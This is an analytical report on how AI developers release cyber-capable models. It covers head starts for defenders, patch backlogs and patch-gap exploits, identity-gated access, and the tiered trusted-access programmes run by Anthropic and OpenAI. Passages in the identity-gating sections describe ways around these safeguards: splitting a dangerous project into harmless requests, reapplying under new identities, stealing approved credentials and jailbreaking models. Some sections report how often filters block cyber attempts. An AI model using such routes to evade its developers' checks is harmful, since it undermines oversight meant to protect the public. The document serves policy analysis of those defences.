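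One of the June results was a flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found in how Firefox runs WebAssembly, a format for fast programs on web pages. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which hackers win money for breaking into popular products. Five of the six registered Firefox entries were then withdrawn, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The timing suggests that the patch broke the entrants' attacks, so several skilled people had probably found the same flaw independently. Finding and fixing flaws early is most useful when attackers would have found the same ones.

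### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

The figures of 10,000 and 129,000 don't count repairs, and a flaw that a defender knows about but hasn't fixed is about as useful to an attacker as before. The share of findings patched by the end of the head start would be a much better measure of whether early access worked.

After a model reports a flaw, someone has to reproduce it, check whether it's new and judge how serious it is. If the flaw is in somebody else's code, they have to tell the maintainers privately. A maintainer then writes a fix and tests that it doesn't break anything, and users have to install it. A company can speed up the search by paying for more computing power, but most of the later steps depend on people who know the code, and there may be only two or three of them.

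Anthropic said in June that verifying, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck, and that it planned to move its support gradually from finding flaws to getting them fixed. In the same month, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) warned that "discovery alone does not protect users", and that many maintainers were sorting through more reports with the same limited time. OpenAI responded by paying for human review as well as AI. This took a lot of expert labour for 19 projects. Trail of Bits, a security firm, put its entire research organisation on the effort, and its engineers checked findings and helped write patches.

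Suppose a volunteer project can verify and fix 20 flaws a month, and early users of a new model start reporting 50 a month. The backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 180 after six months. Giving more people the model would make the backlog grow faster unless they also sent usable fixes. The volunteers might also fix flaws more slowly than before, because they have to read the reports to know which ones matter.

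AI can do some of this work too. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before releasing it. Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, suggests a fix with each finding but requires a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in earlier donations. But credits pay for use of the model, and many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Unless models become trusted to judge their own patches, the credits will probably help most in projects that already have someone to review the results.

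### When a patch gives the flaw away

Publishing a patch protects the people who install it but can endanger those who haven't. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out which flaw the patch fixes. In open-source software, this can start before users are able to update, because developers put the fix in public code first and then spend days or weeks testing and distributing it. The time between publishing a fix and getting it to users is called the *patch gap*.

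In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit this gap in Firefox. They gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the public code changes that followed it. For about $1,000 in computing per version, the model produced an attack that could read files on a victim's computer when the victim opened a web page. The attack worked on all six Firefox releases from 17 September to 26 October and took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

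Public fixes did not reveal every flaw the attack needed. Firefox runs web pages inside a restricted compartment, so an attacker has to take control of the page's process and then escape the compartment. For the escape, GLM-5.3 rediscovered a previously unpublished flaw each time. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch AI's researchers reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed even though it cost around $100,000, so the danger differs greatly between products. Anthropic's researchers succeeded with Chrome flaws that were already known, using a smaller version of GLM-5.3 to combine two of them into an exploit for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention.

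In response, Mozilla plans to publish some fixes for different layers of defence at different times, so that an attacker who works out how to take over a page has fewer clues about how to escape from it (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). It already keeps some of its tests private until the update reaches users, because a test that checks for a flaw can reveal how to trigger it. Neither measure protects users who wait months to install the update.

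The patch gap, the time between publishing a fix and installing it, makes the end of a head start more dangerous than it looks. During the head start, defenders publish an unusually large number of fixes, and each may help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Attackers who later get a capable model can start from these fixes instead of searching for new flaws, and can target everyone who updates slowly. Keeping fixes secret would be worse, since nobody could install them, so the practical answer is to shorten the patch gap.

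### How much a head start can protect

A simple calculation combines these factors. Suppose all important software contains dangerous flaws, and defenders of a share *c* of that software have access to a model that can find the flaws. The head start lasts *L* months. Defenders need *s* months to find the flaws, which leaves *L − s* months for repairs. They fix half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the half-life of patching.

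After one half-life, half of the flaws are left; after two, a quarter. At the end of the head start, the share still open in software with access is therefore 2^(−(L − s)/h). Software without access stays fully exposed. Across all the software, the exposure left is:

Exposure left = 1 − c(1 − 2^(−(L − s)/h))

If a head start lasts six months, discovery takes one month and patching has a half-life of two months, defenders have five months for repairs. That is 2.5 half-lives, after which about 18% of the flaws in their software remain. Total exposure is 18% if every defender has access, but 67% if only 40% of the software has defenders with access. The table varies the length of the head start and keeps the discovery time and patching half-life the same.

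| Head start | Access for all (c = 1) | Access for 70% | Access for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 35% | 55% | 74% |
| 6 months | 18% | 42% | 67% |
| 12 months | 2% | 32% | 61% |

A head start protects little if few defenders get it, and making it longer hardly helps. If the defenders of 40% of the software have access, exposure can never fall below 60%, however long attackers wait. Doubling the head start from six to twelve months lowers exposure from 67% to 61%. The developer could get the same improvement with a six-month head start by raising coverage from 40% to about 48%.

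Wider access adds risk, because every new user could misuse the model or lose control of an account. But in this example the developer can accept some of that risk. If raising coverage from 40% to 70% cut the head start from six months to four, exposure would still fall from 67% to 55%. The wider programme would do worse only if the head start shrank to less than three months. If patching had a half-life of four months instead of two, even universal access would leave 42% of the flaws open after six months.

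The inputs, including the two-month half-life of patching, are only illustrative. The real half-life varies greatly between a browser that updates itself and a machine in a factory. The formula applies only when the head start is at least as long as the discovery period. If the head start is shorter, nothing gets fixed and exposure is 100%.

The calculation makes narrow programmes look worse than they are, because it treats every flaw as equally dangerous and assumes that defenders without access fix nothing. A single fix in the Linux kernel can protect millions of machines whose owners are not part of Project Glasswing. *c* is therefore a share of software, not of organisations, and a developer can raise it quickly by giving access to maintainers of widely used code. Anthropic seems to have followed this reasoning in June, when it added about 150 organisations and estimated that a major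 attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

Other simplifications make the results too optimistic. Defenders don't find every flaw within a month, the half-life gets longer when reports arrive faster than people can handle them, and published patches help attackers. The formula also assumes that attackers have no comparable ability until the last day of the head start, but they may have stolen access or jailbroken a closed model earlier.

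The largest omission is that the supply of flaws isn't fixed. Each better model finds some that the previous one missed. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that successive rounds of work with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs" in Firefox. Even so, after Mozilla had spent much of the year fixing what earlier models found, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1.

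New kinds of attack also restart the process. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had built with no deliberate way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But the newer of the two models needed only about 15 hours and $168 for a typical success. If open-weight models catch up after the same delay as before, defenders have until between April and July 2027 to prepare for such attacks, and many will still be installing this year's patches.

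## Identity gating: what a check on the user can establish

Unlike a staged release, identity gating can keep some people out indefinitely, because access depends on who they have shown themselves to be. A developer that asks for an email address and a payment card learns a little about its customers, but it isn't gating by identity if it then gives them all the same model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of ways to govern AI models in use, describes a stricter practice in which the platform verifies each customer's account and keeps request logs that it can trace to that customer. This still stops short of a full background check.

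OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published in April, argues for gating because risk "isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Whether the shift is wise depends on what a developer can learn by verifying users, which is less than the word "verification" suggests.

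### Five facts about a user

Suppose a tester at a security firm asks a model to write an exploit for a flaw in a client's payroll server. The model's developer might want to know five things before allowing the request.

| What a check may establish | Typical evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A person exists | A credential limited to one per person | Which person it is |
| The account holder is that person | A passport matched to a face, then a secure login | What the person does for a living |
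| The person holds a role | Confirmation from an employer or a professional body | Whether this job is part of the role |
| The task is authorised | A contract naming the systems to test | What the person will do with the result |
| The intent is benign | Past conduct, references | What the person will do next |

Even the first fact takes some work to establish, because fake people are easy to create online. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The holder uses a different pseudonym with each online service, and nobody, including the issuer, can link the pseudonyms. A service can therefore ban someone and be fairly confident that they won't return under a new name. With such a credential, the tester could show that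 their account isn't one of 200 run by the same person, but not that they work in security.

A developer needs documents to link an account to a named person. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, divides the process into three steps. The checker collects enough evidence to single out one real person, confirms that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and then confirms that the applicant is its rightful owner.

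They also set three levels of assurance. The lowest aims to stop mass automated sign-ups and invented identities, and the middle level also covers simple forgeries and stolen documents. The highest requires the applicant to go to a controlled site, deal directly with trained staff and provide a biometric such as a fingerprint, so a developer that checks people only online can reach the middle level at best. Adler and colleagues doubt one common online method, comparing a selfie with an identity document, because AI makes it easier to fake the face.

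The NIST guidelines cover only people, not companies. They don't address whether someone is suitable for a service, so a convicted fraudster with a genuine passport could pass an identity check at the highest level.

Evidence of a user's role can come from an employer, a professional body or a record of published security work. It goes out of date when the user changes jobs, and the developer may not find out. Authorisation is narrower than a role because it covers only particular systems. A security tester's firm may have a contract to test a client's payroll server but not its email system, so the developer would need to see the contract and compare it with what the tester does. For requests about source code, the developer could ask the user to prove control of the project, although many useful security reports come from people who don't control the code they study.

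These documents don't prove benign intent, because they describe the past or the present, and intent concerns what the user will do with the answer. A user may also have good intent without authorisation, or the reverse. A hobbyist who probes a hospital's network to warn the hospital means well but has no permission, while a tester with a valid contract might keep a copy of the exploit and sell it. Past conduct is the best available evidence of intent, but it is little help in predicting what someone will do with a capability they have never had access to, or whether someone who has been honest for ten years will take a bribe.

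### What banks learned from knowing their customers

*Know-your-customer* checks come from banking, where they are part of the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The check made when a customer opens an account is only one part of the system. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of financial institutions. They must identify customers, assess each one's risk, and look harder at those who seem risky. They must also find out who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer, monitor accounts over time, and report suspicious activity to the government.

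Egan and Heim wanted the US government to extend this model to companies that rent out computing power for training AI models. Above a set amount of computing, these companies would verify customers and their owners, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report high-risk cases to the government. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) later argued that compute providers should have legal obligations of this kind. Both proposals focus on people who build powerful models. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also describes checks by AI companies on people who use models with dangerous abilities. Trusted access programmes resemble this version.

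Banking shows how people get around such checks. Criminals hid behind shell companies, so the US government introduced a rule requiring companies to report who controls them. An AI developer that gives a small security start-up access could be deceived in the same way if it checks the company's registration but not its owners. US banks also had to report transactions that exceeded $10,000 in one day, so people divided their money across several days or accounts, a practice called *structuring*. An AI user can similarly divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests, as Wybitul's virus example showed, or spread it across several developers so that none of them sees the whole project.

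US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, but customers also became more evasive. The system is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274.1 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States.

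Even after its checks, a bank often has to take a customer's word about the purpose of a payment. Egan and Heim acknowledge that their own proposal has a similar weakness, because cloud companies use privacy as a selling point and some have made it technically impossible to inspect their customers' data. They suggest inferring the purpose from the type of computing a customer orders and how long it runs. A developer that can read its users' requests has much better evidence of purpose, but it still has to guess what happens after the model answers.

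### Keeping people out and holding them to account

A check that can't establish intent may still reduce misuse. It can screen out malicious applicants, deter people who would otherwise pass, or help investigators find the culprit after an attack.

A name is of little use for screening unless it appears on a list of sanctioned people or known offenders. Evidence of a role and an authorised task is more useful, because most criminals would have to fake it. The name matters most for accountability. In an example from Temoshok and colleagues, a dam's operator wants to know who changed the amount of water released, even if everyone with access had permission to be there.

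Deterrence depends on users believing that the developer can trace them and that somebody will act on what it finds. It probably works well on salaried testers, who have careers to lose, but it works poorly on government hackers, criminals beyond the reach of the courts, and anyone using a stolen identity.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares customer checks on buyers of computing power to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before the worker can evade it, and compares later inspections to tax audits. The payroll comparison overstates what identity checks achieve. A worker can't evade tax that has already been withheld, but a user who passes an identity check can still misuse their access at any time. Identity checks therefore need to be followed by some equivalent of an audit.

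The records for such an audit may not last long. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's cloud platform keeps its logs for 90 days in its standard tier, and for 60 days for certain powerful models in dual-use settings, including Claude Mythos. If someone uses a model to write an exploit in January and deploys it in June, the model's developer may still know who its customers were but not which of them wrote the exploit. Some customers also have *zero data retention*, meaning the developer keeps no record of their prompts and answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit such arrangements for its more permissive cyber models. It was especially concerned about customers who reach its models through another company's platform, where it may know less about the user and the purpose.

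### Choosing defenders as well as checking them

The checks described so far concern whether an applicant is safe to admit. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report, also considers who would do the most good with access. Its strategy, *differential access*, is to shape access to advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The strategy includes three approaches for different levels of danger.

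| Approach | When it fits | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk capabilities | Most or all users, with extra help for chosen defenders |
| Manage access | Medium-risk and some higher-risk capabilities | Vetted users, often in tiers |
| Deny by default | Capabilities that could give small criminal groups the power of a state | Very few defenders, under close supervision |

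A developer chooses between verifying users and releasing in stages partly by testing the model in several areas of cybersecurity and using its highest score. A model that performs like a beginner at one task and like a government's hackers at another is rated at the level of the government's hackers.

The danger of leaving defenders without tools is only one reason to favour them. Large organisations have good reason to adopt AI for security, but they often do so more slowly than attackers. Security also depends heavily on a few suppliers. When attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software, they breached 18,000 organisations.

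*Asymmetry by Design* ranks defenders by how much depends on them and how safely they could use the model. Makers of operating systems rank high on both. Many water and energy companies are just as important but lack the staff to use such tools, so they need help as well as access. Independent security researchers are a lower priority because fewer people depend on them directly, though they can quickly find flaws in widely used software.

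In the report's sample tiers, the most trusted defenders can automate entire operations that would look clearly malicious coming from anyone else. The next group can develop proofs of concept but can't get detailed plans for attacking a named target. Everyone else has access with the usual safeguards.

To run such tiers, a developer needs to vet applicants, authenticate them at each login, monitor their use, and have controls that can release one capability without releasing all of them. Limiting how many requests a customer can make is a crude control because it makes the model less useful for every task, whereas a classifier can block exploit writing without affecting other tasks. The developer can also end a defender's access once a particular job is done, such as finding and fixing flaws in one piece of software.

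Under the most restrictive form of access, the developer or a government could use the model on a defender's behalf, for example by simulating an attack on a power company and reporting the weaknesses it found. The company's staff would have no access to the model, so they could not misuse it or lose the password to it. But the company would have to let the developer or government into its most sensitive systems, and if a government ran the service, the company might worry that the government would keep the flaws secret for its own use.

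OpenAI objects to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wants objective criteria and automated checks that can admit both large and small defenders. This disagreement is partly about how many organisations a developer can admit. If it can safely admit only 50, it makes sense to choose those whose software protects the most people. If it can check thousands of applicants cheaply, it has much less reason to rank them.

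### Where the argument can break

Identity gating is meant to separate legitimate users from malicious ones. It can misjudge some individuals and still help, as long as malicious users are rarer among the people admitted than among those who applied. A professional who sells exploits on the side has genuine credentials, a real employer and often an authorised task, so no document check will stop them. But corrupt professionals are probably much less common than criminals who have no professional record.

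Identity gating also depends on credentials staying with the people who were approved. Attackers have a reason to target approved firms, since one stolen login gets them past every check the firm passed. Developers can require hardware security keys, recheck users regularly, and refuse firms with poor security. For the most dangerous models, they can limit access to locked-down terminals in controlled buildings. These measures make theft harder, but they do less to stop an employee from lending or selling access.

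Monitoring is supposed to catch what screening misses, but a defender testing an exploit looks much like an attacker. Defenders also want to keep their work private because their requests may reveal flaws they haven't fixed yet, so a developer that monitors less may win customers from one that monitors more. The identity check is a partial remedy because it gives the developer something to compare behaviour with. If a hospital's security team has access for testing the hospital's systems, a scan of a foreign bank stands out even if every command looks routine. Developers might also analyse encrypted records without reading them, although methods that protect privacy this well may need more research before they are practical at scale.

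Gating also protects little once the people refused can get an equally capable model elsewhere, which may take only about four months. This is a serious objection to permanent gates but a weaker one to temporary ones. A developer can use the gate while its model is clearly ahead and relax it once an open equivalent exists, since the gate then mostly burdens honest users. *Asymmetry by Design* recommends roughly this approach.

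### Fifty malicious users

Even an accurate check can leave a developer with a hard decision. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access, 500 of them are malicious, and the check admits 95% of legitimate applicants and stops 90% of malicious ones. These figures are invented, and a real developer would not know how many of its applicants were malicious.

| | Legitimate | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 99,500 | 500 |
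| Admitted | 94,525 | 50 |
| Refused | 4,975 | 450 |

The check greatly reduces the share of malicious users, from one in 200 applicants to about one in 1,900 of those admitted. But about 92% of the people it refuses are legitimate, or about 11 for every malicious user it stops. The check admits 95% of legitimate applicants, but there are so many of them that the 5% it wrongly refuses far outnumber all the attackers who applied. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that someone is malicious.

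Whether 50 malicious users are tolerable depends on how much harm each can do. If each causes $10,000 of damage, the total is $500,000, or about $5 per legitimate user admitted, so access would be worthwhile if it were even slightly useful to legitimate users. If each causes $100 million of damage, the total is $5 billion, or about $53,000 per legitimate user, and few defenders would get that much value from the model.

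Averages are less helpful when a single success would be a catastrophe. Suppose each malicious user who gets in has a 2% chance of causing one, independently of the others. With 50 such users, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. To bring it below 10%, the developer would have to admit no more than five, which means stopping 99% of malicious applicants instead of 90%. A check that is strict enough for a capability that finds ordinary software flaws may therefore be far too weak for one that could disable a power grid. Tiers let the developer use the stricter check only for the capabilities that need it, so fewer honest users face it.

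The 90% figure is also unlikely to last, because determined applicants learn how the check works, much as bank customers learned to stay below $10,000. They can also reapply. If each of the 500 malicious applicants makes up to five attempts under new identities, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, about 205 get in. Limiting each person to one application, as a personhood credential would allow, brings the number back to 50 unless people buy or borrow credentials.

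Those 50 probably won't be a random tenth of the malicious applicants, because the people most likely to pass are those who can build a convincing work history, set up a plausible company or recruit an insider. They may also have the skill and patience to do the most damage with a working exploit, so stopping 90% of malicious applicants could prevent much less than 90% of the harm.

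## How current programmes decide who gets in

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes for cybersecurity, and both sort the people they admit into tiers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program took its present form on 6 October 2026. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February 2026 and is now called Daybreak. Anthropic publishes a fairly exact list of the evidence it accepts from organisations. OpenAI gives much less detail on this but requires individual applicants to do more to secure their accounts.

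### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October, Anthropic ran Project Glasswing separately from an older version of the Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted security teams weaker safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the merged programme offers the Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models in every tier. The tiers differ in how far Anthropic relaxes its cyber filters.

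A lot of security work needs no approval. Any customer can ask Claude to review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. The programme is for work that the filters would otherwise block, such as *penetration testing*, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, and *red teaming*, in which a team imitates a real attacker. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out these terms:

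| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
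| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

The right tier depends on what a team does, not on how important its employer is. A team that investigates break-ins at a power company belongs in Defense Access. Specialized Access is for teams with permission to attack systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that banks use to pay each other.

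In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that overload a service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. The rule on stated intent will catch only careless attackers, since others will leave their intent out. Red Team users still face automatic blocks on some work that sounds permitted, including deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Approval applies only to cybersecurity, so a verified penetration tester faces the same biology filters as everyone else.

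Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. The model attempted each challenge five times per tier. Without programme access, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%).

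ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards. That figure can't come from 50 pass-or-fail attempts, so Anthropic must have run or scored the baseline differently. Still, the Red Team filters apparently made no difference on this benchmark. Anthropic says the results give it confidence to share these abilities more widely, but they also mean that nearly all the protection in the Red Team tier has to come from choosing the right users and monitoring what they do. The four successes under Defense Access also matter, because individuals can join that tier after a review of about two days.

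### The evidence Anthropic asks for

Applicants use an online portal, where they first choose to verify as a business or as an individual. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An owner or administrator of the organisation's account submits one application for the organisation, and the approval doesn't carry over to its other accounts.

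For Defense Access, applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations also attest to basic account security. Anthropic therefore has some confidence about who is applying, but may have only the applicant's own description as evidence of the work they do. Help Net Security lists individual researchers "with a record of reporting vulnerabilities" among those who may qualify, but Anthropic doesn't specify a minimum record.

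Red Team Access requires evidence of a role, and what counts depends on the applicant. An established testing firm needs just one of the following in its own name:

- a listing as an organisation that can assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recent credit in CVE for finding a flaw
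- a testing accreditation such as CREST or CHECK

A smaller firm with none of these has to show that it registered as a business at least a year ago, advertises testing services and employs at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the past 12 months. Together these are harder to fake than any single document, and anyone who sets up a company just to pass the check has to wait a year before applying this way.

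A company's own red team must prove that the company takes security seriously, for example with an independent audit report or a paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year. It must also name the team and its leader, give its approximate size, show some evidence of its skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Government red teams must meet similar requirements but don't have to prove that they have a security programme.

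The CVE credit looks like the easiest route. A firm can earn one by finding and honestly reporting a single flaw, which proves competence but is weak evidence of what the firm will do next. Anthropic can still reject an applicant that meets the listed requirements. It prefers evidence it can check in a public registry or on the issuer's site. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence has to match the applicant's.

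To get Specialized Access, an organisation must show that it is allowed to test critical systems and must list the tasks that Red Team Access would block. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. This is the only step in either programme where the published rules involve an outside body in the decision.

### After Anthropic approves an applicant

While Anthropic reviews an application for an upper tier, it gives the applicant any lower tier they qualify for. Applicants it refuses can reapply after seven days, so someone seeking Defense Access could make five attempts in under six weeks. Repeated attempts are less dangerous here than in the earlier example of applicants who reapply under new identities, because Anthropic can compare each application with the previous one if the person uses the same documents.

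In most organisations, an administrator must then turn on access for particular people. On Anthropic's platform for developers, the administrator creates or chooses a workspace (a separate area with its own members) and assigns it a tier. Only members of the team named in the application may join workspaces in the two upper tiers. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit of 75 or 25 users, and if the organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users falls back within it. On the small Team plan, by contrast, approval covers everyone on the account.

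The security requirements are meant to limit access to the people Anthropic approved. Defense Access requires *multi-factor authentication*, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password. Organisations must also replace their API keys, the secret strings that let software use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access requires authentication that resists phishing, so a user can't give away the second proof by typing it into a fake website. Anthropic also stops accepting long-lived API keys in this tier. It recommends replacing them with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own systems and receives temporary credentials.

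Organisations in the upper tiers must use phishing-resistant authentication, company email accounts and devices that they control. They must also restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks on their staff. Specialized Access adds malware protection on devices and single sign-on, which lets an organisation manage its staff's logins in one place. Anthropic's developer platform enforces some of these rules by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets them. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it complies, and relies on it to do the checks properly.

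Anthropic requires members to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review the warnings its automated systems raise. As an exception, organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models with zero data retention can keep that arrangement for internal work. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control, which could reduce the need for such exceptions.

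Monitoring gets harder when customers reach Claude through another company's platform. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers many companies' models, doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings, so Anthropic keeps most Bedrock customers out of the programme. Customers of Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

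Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It doesn't describe a formal appeal in its programme rules, but applicants who are refused can reapply, which may partly serve the same purpose.

### Whose systems a member may test

A security firm could undo much of this checking by letting its customers use its access. Anthropic's initial approval therefore covers only *internal use*, which means work on the member's own code, products and systems, as well as independent bug bounty research. Work for clients needs a second approval, and a firm must apply separately for each service it sells.

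Anthropic accepts services in which a firm's staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client can't prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts some defensive products with similar limits, but only with data retention and under Defense Access. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, and it can remove firms that serve customers without approval.

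SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic considers direct, unrestricted access to a model the riskiest arrangement, and believes the risk falls sharply when people receive a specific defensive output, such as a patch. That seems right for patches but less obviously right for penetration tests, because the finished report may explain exactly how to break into the client's network. Even so, a client learns only about its own network, whereas someone with access to the model could ask about anyone's.

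Under this rule, Red Team approval alone doesn't let testing firms use Claude for their main business, which is attacking clients' systems with permission. They also need the second approval, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week.

OpenAI likewise forbids members to extend Daybreak to customers or build it into customer-facing products. Firms that want to do so have a separate route, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which covers security products, managed services and customer engagements, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

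### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI's programme grew quickly after February. In April the company planned to expand it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. OpenAI introduced its current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, on 10 August.

Blue relaxes OpenAI's cyber filters on certain general-purpose models. Red also gives access to specialised models that OpenAI has trained to refuse less often.

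OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. In one example, a user asked for a tool to get around the Mac's password store and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber began to answer.

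Blue users may get more offensive help than the 2.0% figure suggests, depending on how they present the task. In OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, the set of tests on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limit of 300 turns. The refusal test measured whether a model would respond to certain sensitive requests, while ExploitBench measured whether it could turn a flaw into an exploit once it was working on one. A model can evidently refuse nearly all of those requests and still be very good at turning flaws into exploits.

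Blue's effect also varies by model. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol, which require Red. For a few models in between, including GPT-6 Astra, Blue works only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. Anthropic's Defense members, by contrast, can use its most capable models with somewhat relaxed filters. Both companies restrict their lower tier, OpenAI partly by model and Anthropic by type of work.

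### How OpenAI admits organisations

An enterprise applies from within OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its skill in cybersecurity, the work it plans to do and the account it will use. Governments use a separate application form. Buying a contract does not guarantee access.

OpenAI weighs identity and trust, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity community. Anthropic lists the documents it accepts from testing firms, but OpenAI attaches no such list to its criteria. The last criterion concerns the applicant's usefulness rather than safety. This is in some tension with OpenAI's argument in April against deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves, though the company has to set priorities somehow if it can't review everyone at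 once.

Red requires a separate approval and is open only to enterprises, with exceptions for a few individuals. Organisations in Red can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need another approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber, and OpenAI must first verify their security arrangements. Users who sign in through ChatGPT must use the approved workspace. Those who use an API key need one from a project with Red turned on, and their requests must come from a network address on an approved list, so someone who steals the key also needs a way into the organisation's network.

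After approval, refusals don't fall until an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, users must also switch it on. It is off by default, so a security engineer fixing a web page will usually be working under the standard safeguards. This reduces the number of requests that run with weaker protection and may help OpenAI focus its monitoring on them.

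### Matching actions to permission

OpenAI's abuse policy forbids malicious hacking, as well as dual-use work by people who lack authorisation or exceed it. It is hard to know where authorisation ends. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and offers permission settings that can enforce those limits. In Codex, a feature called auto-review checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run, and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behaviour.

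OpenAI added further safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a CyberScoop report that these include more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behaviour, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking. In OpenAI's internal tests, the model also adhered more closely to guardrails that block work outside the agreed scope.

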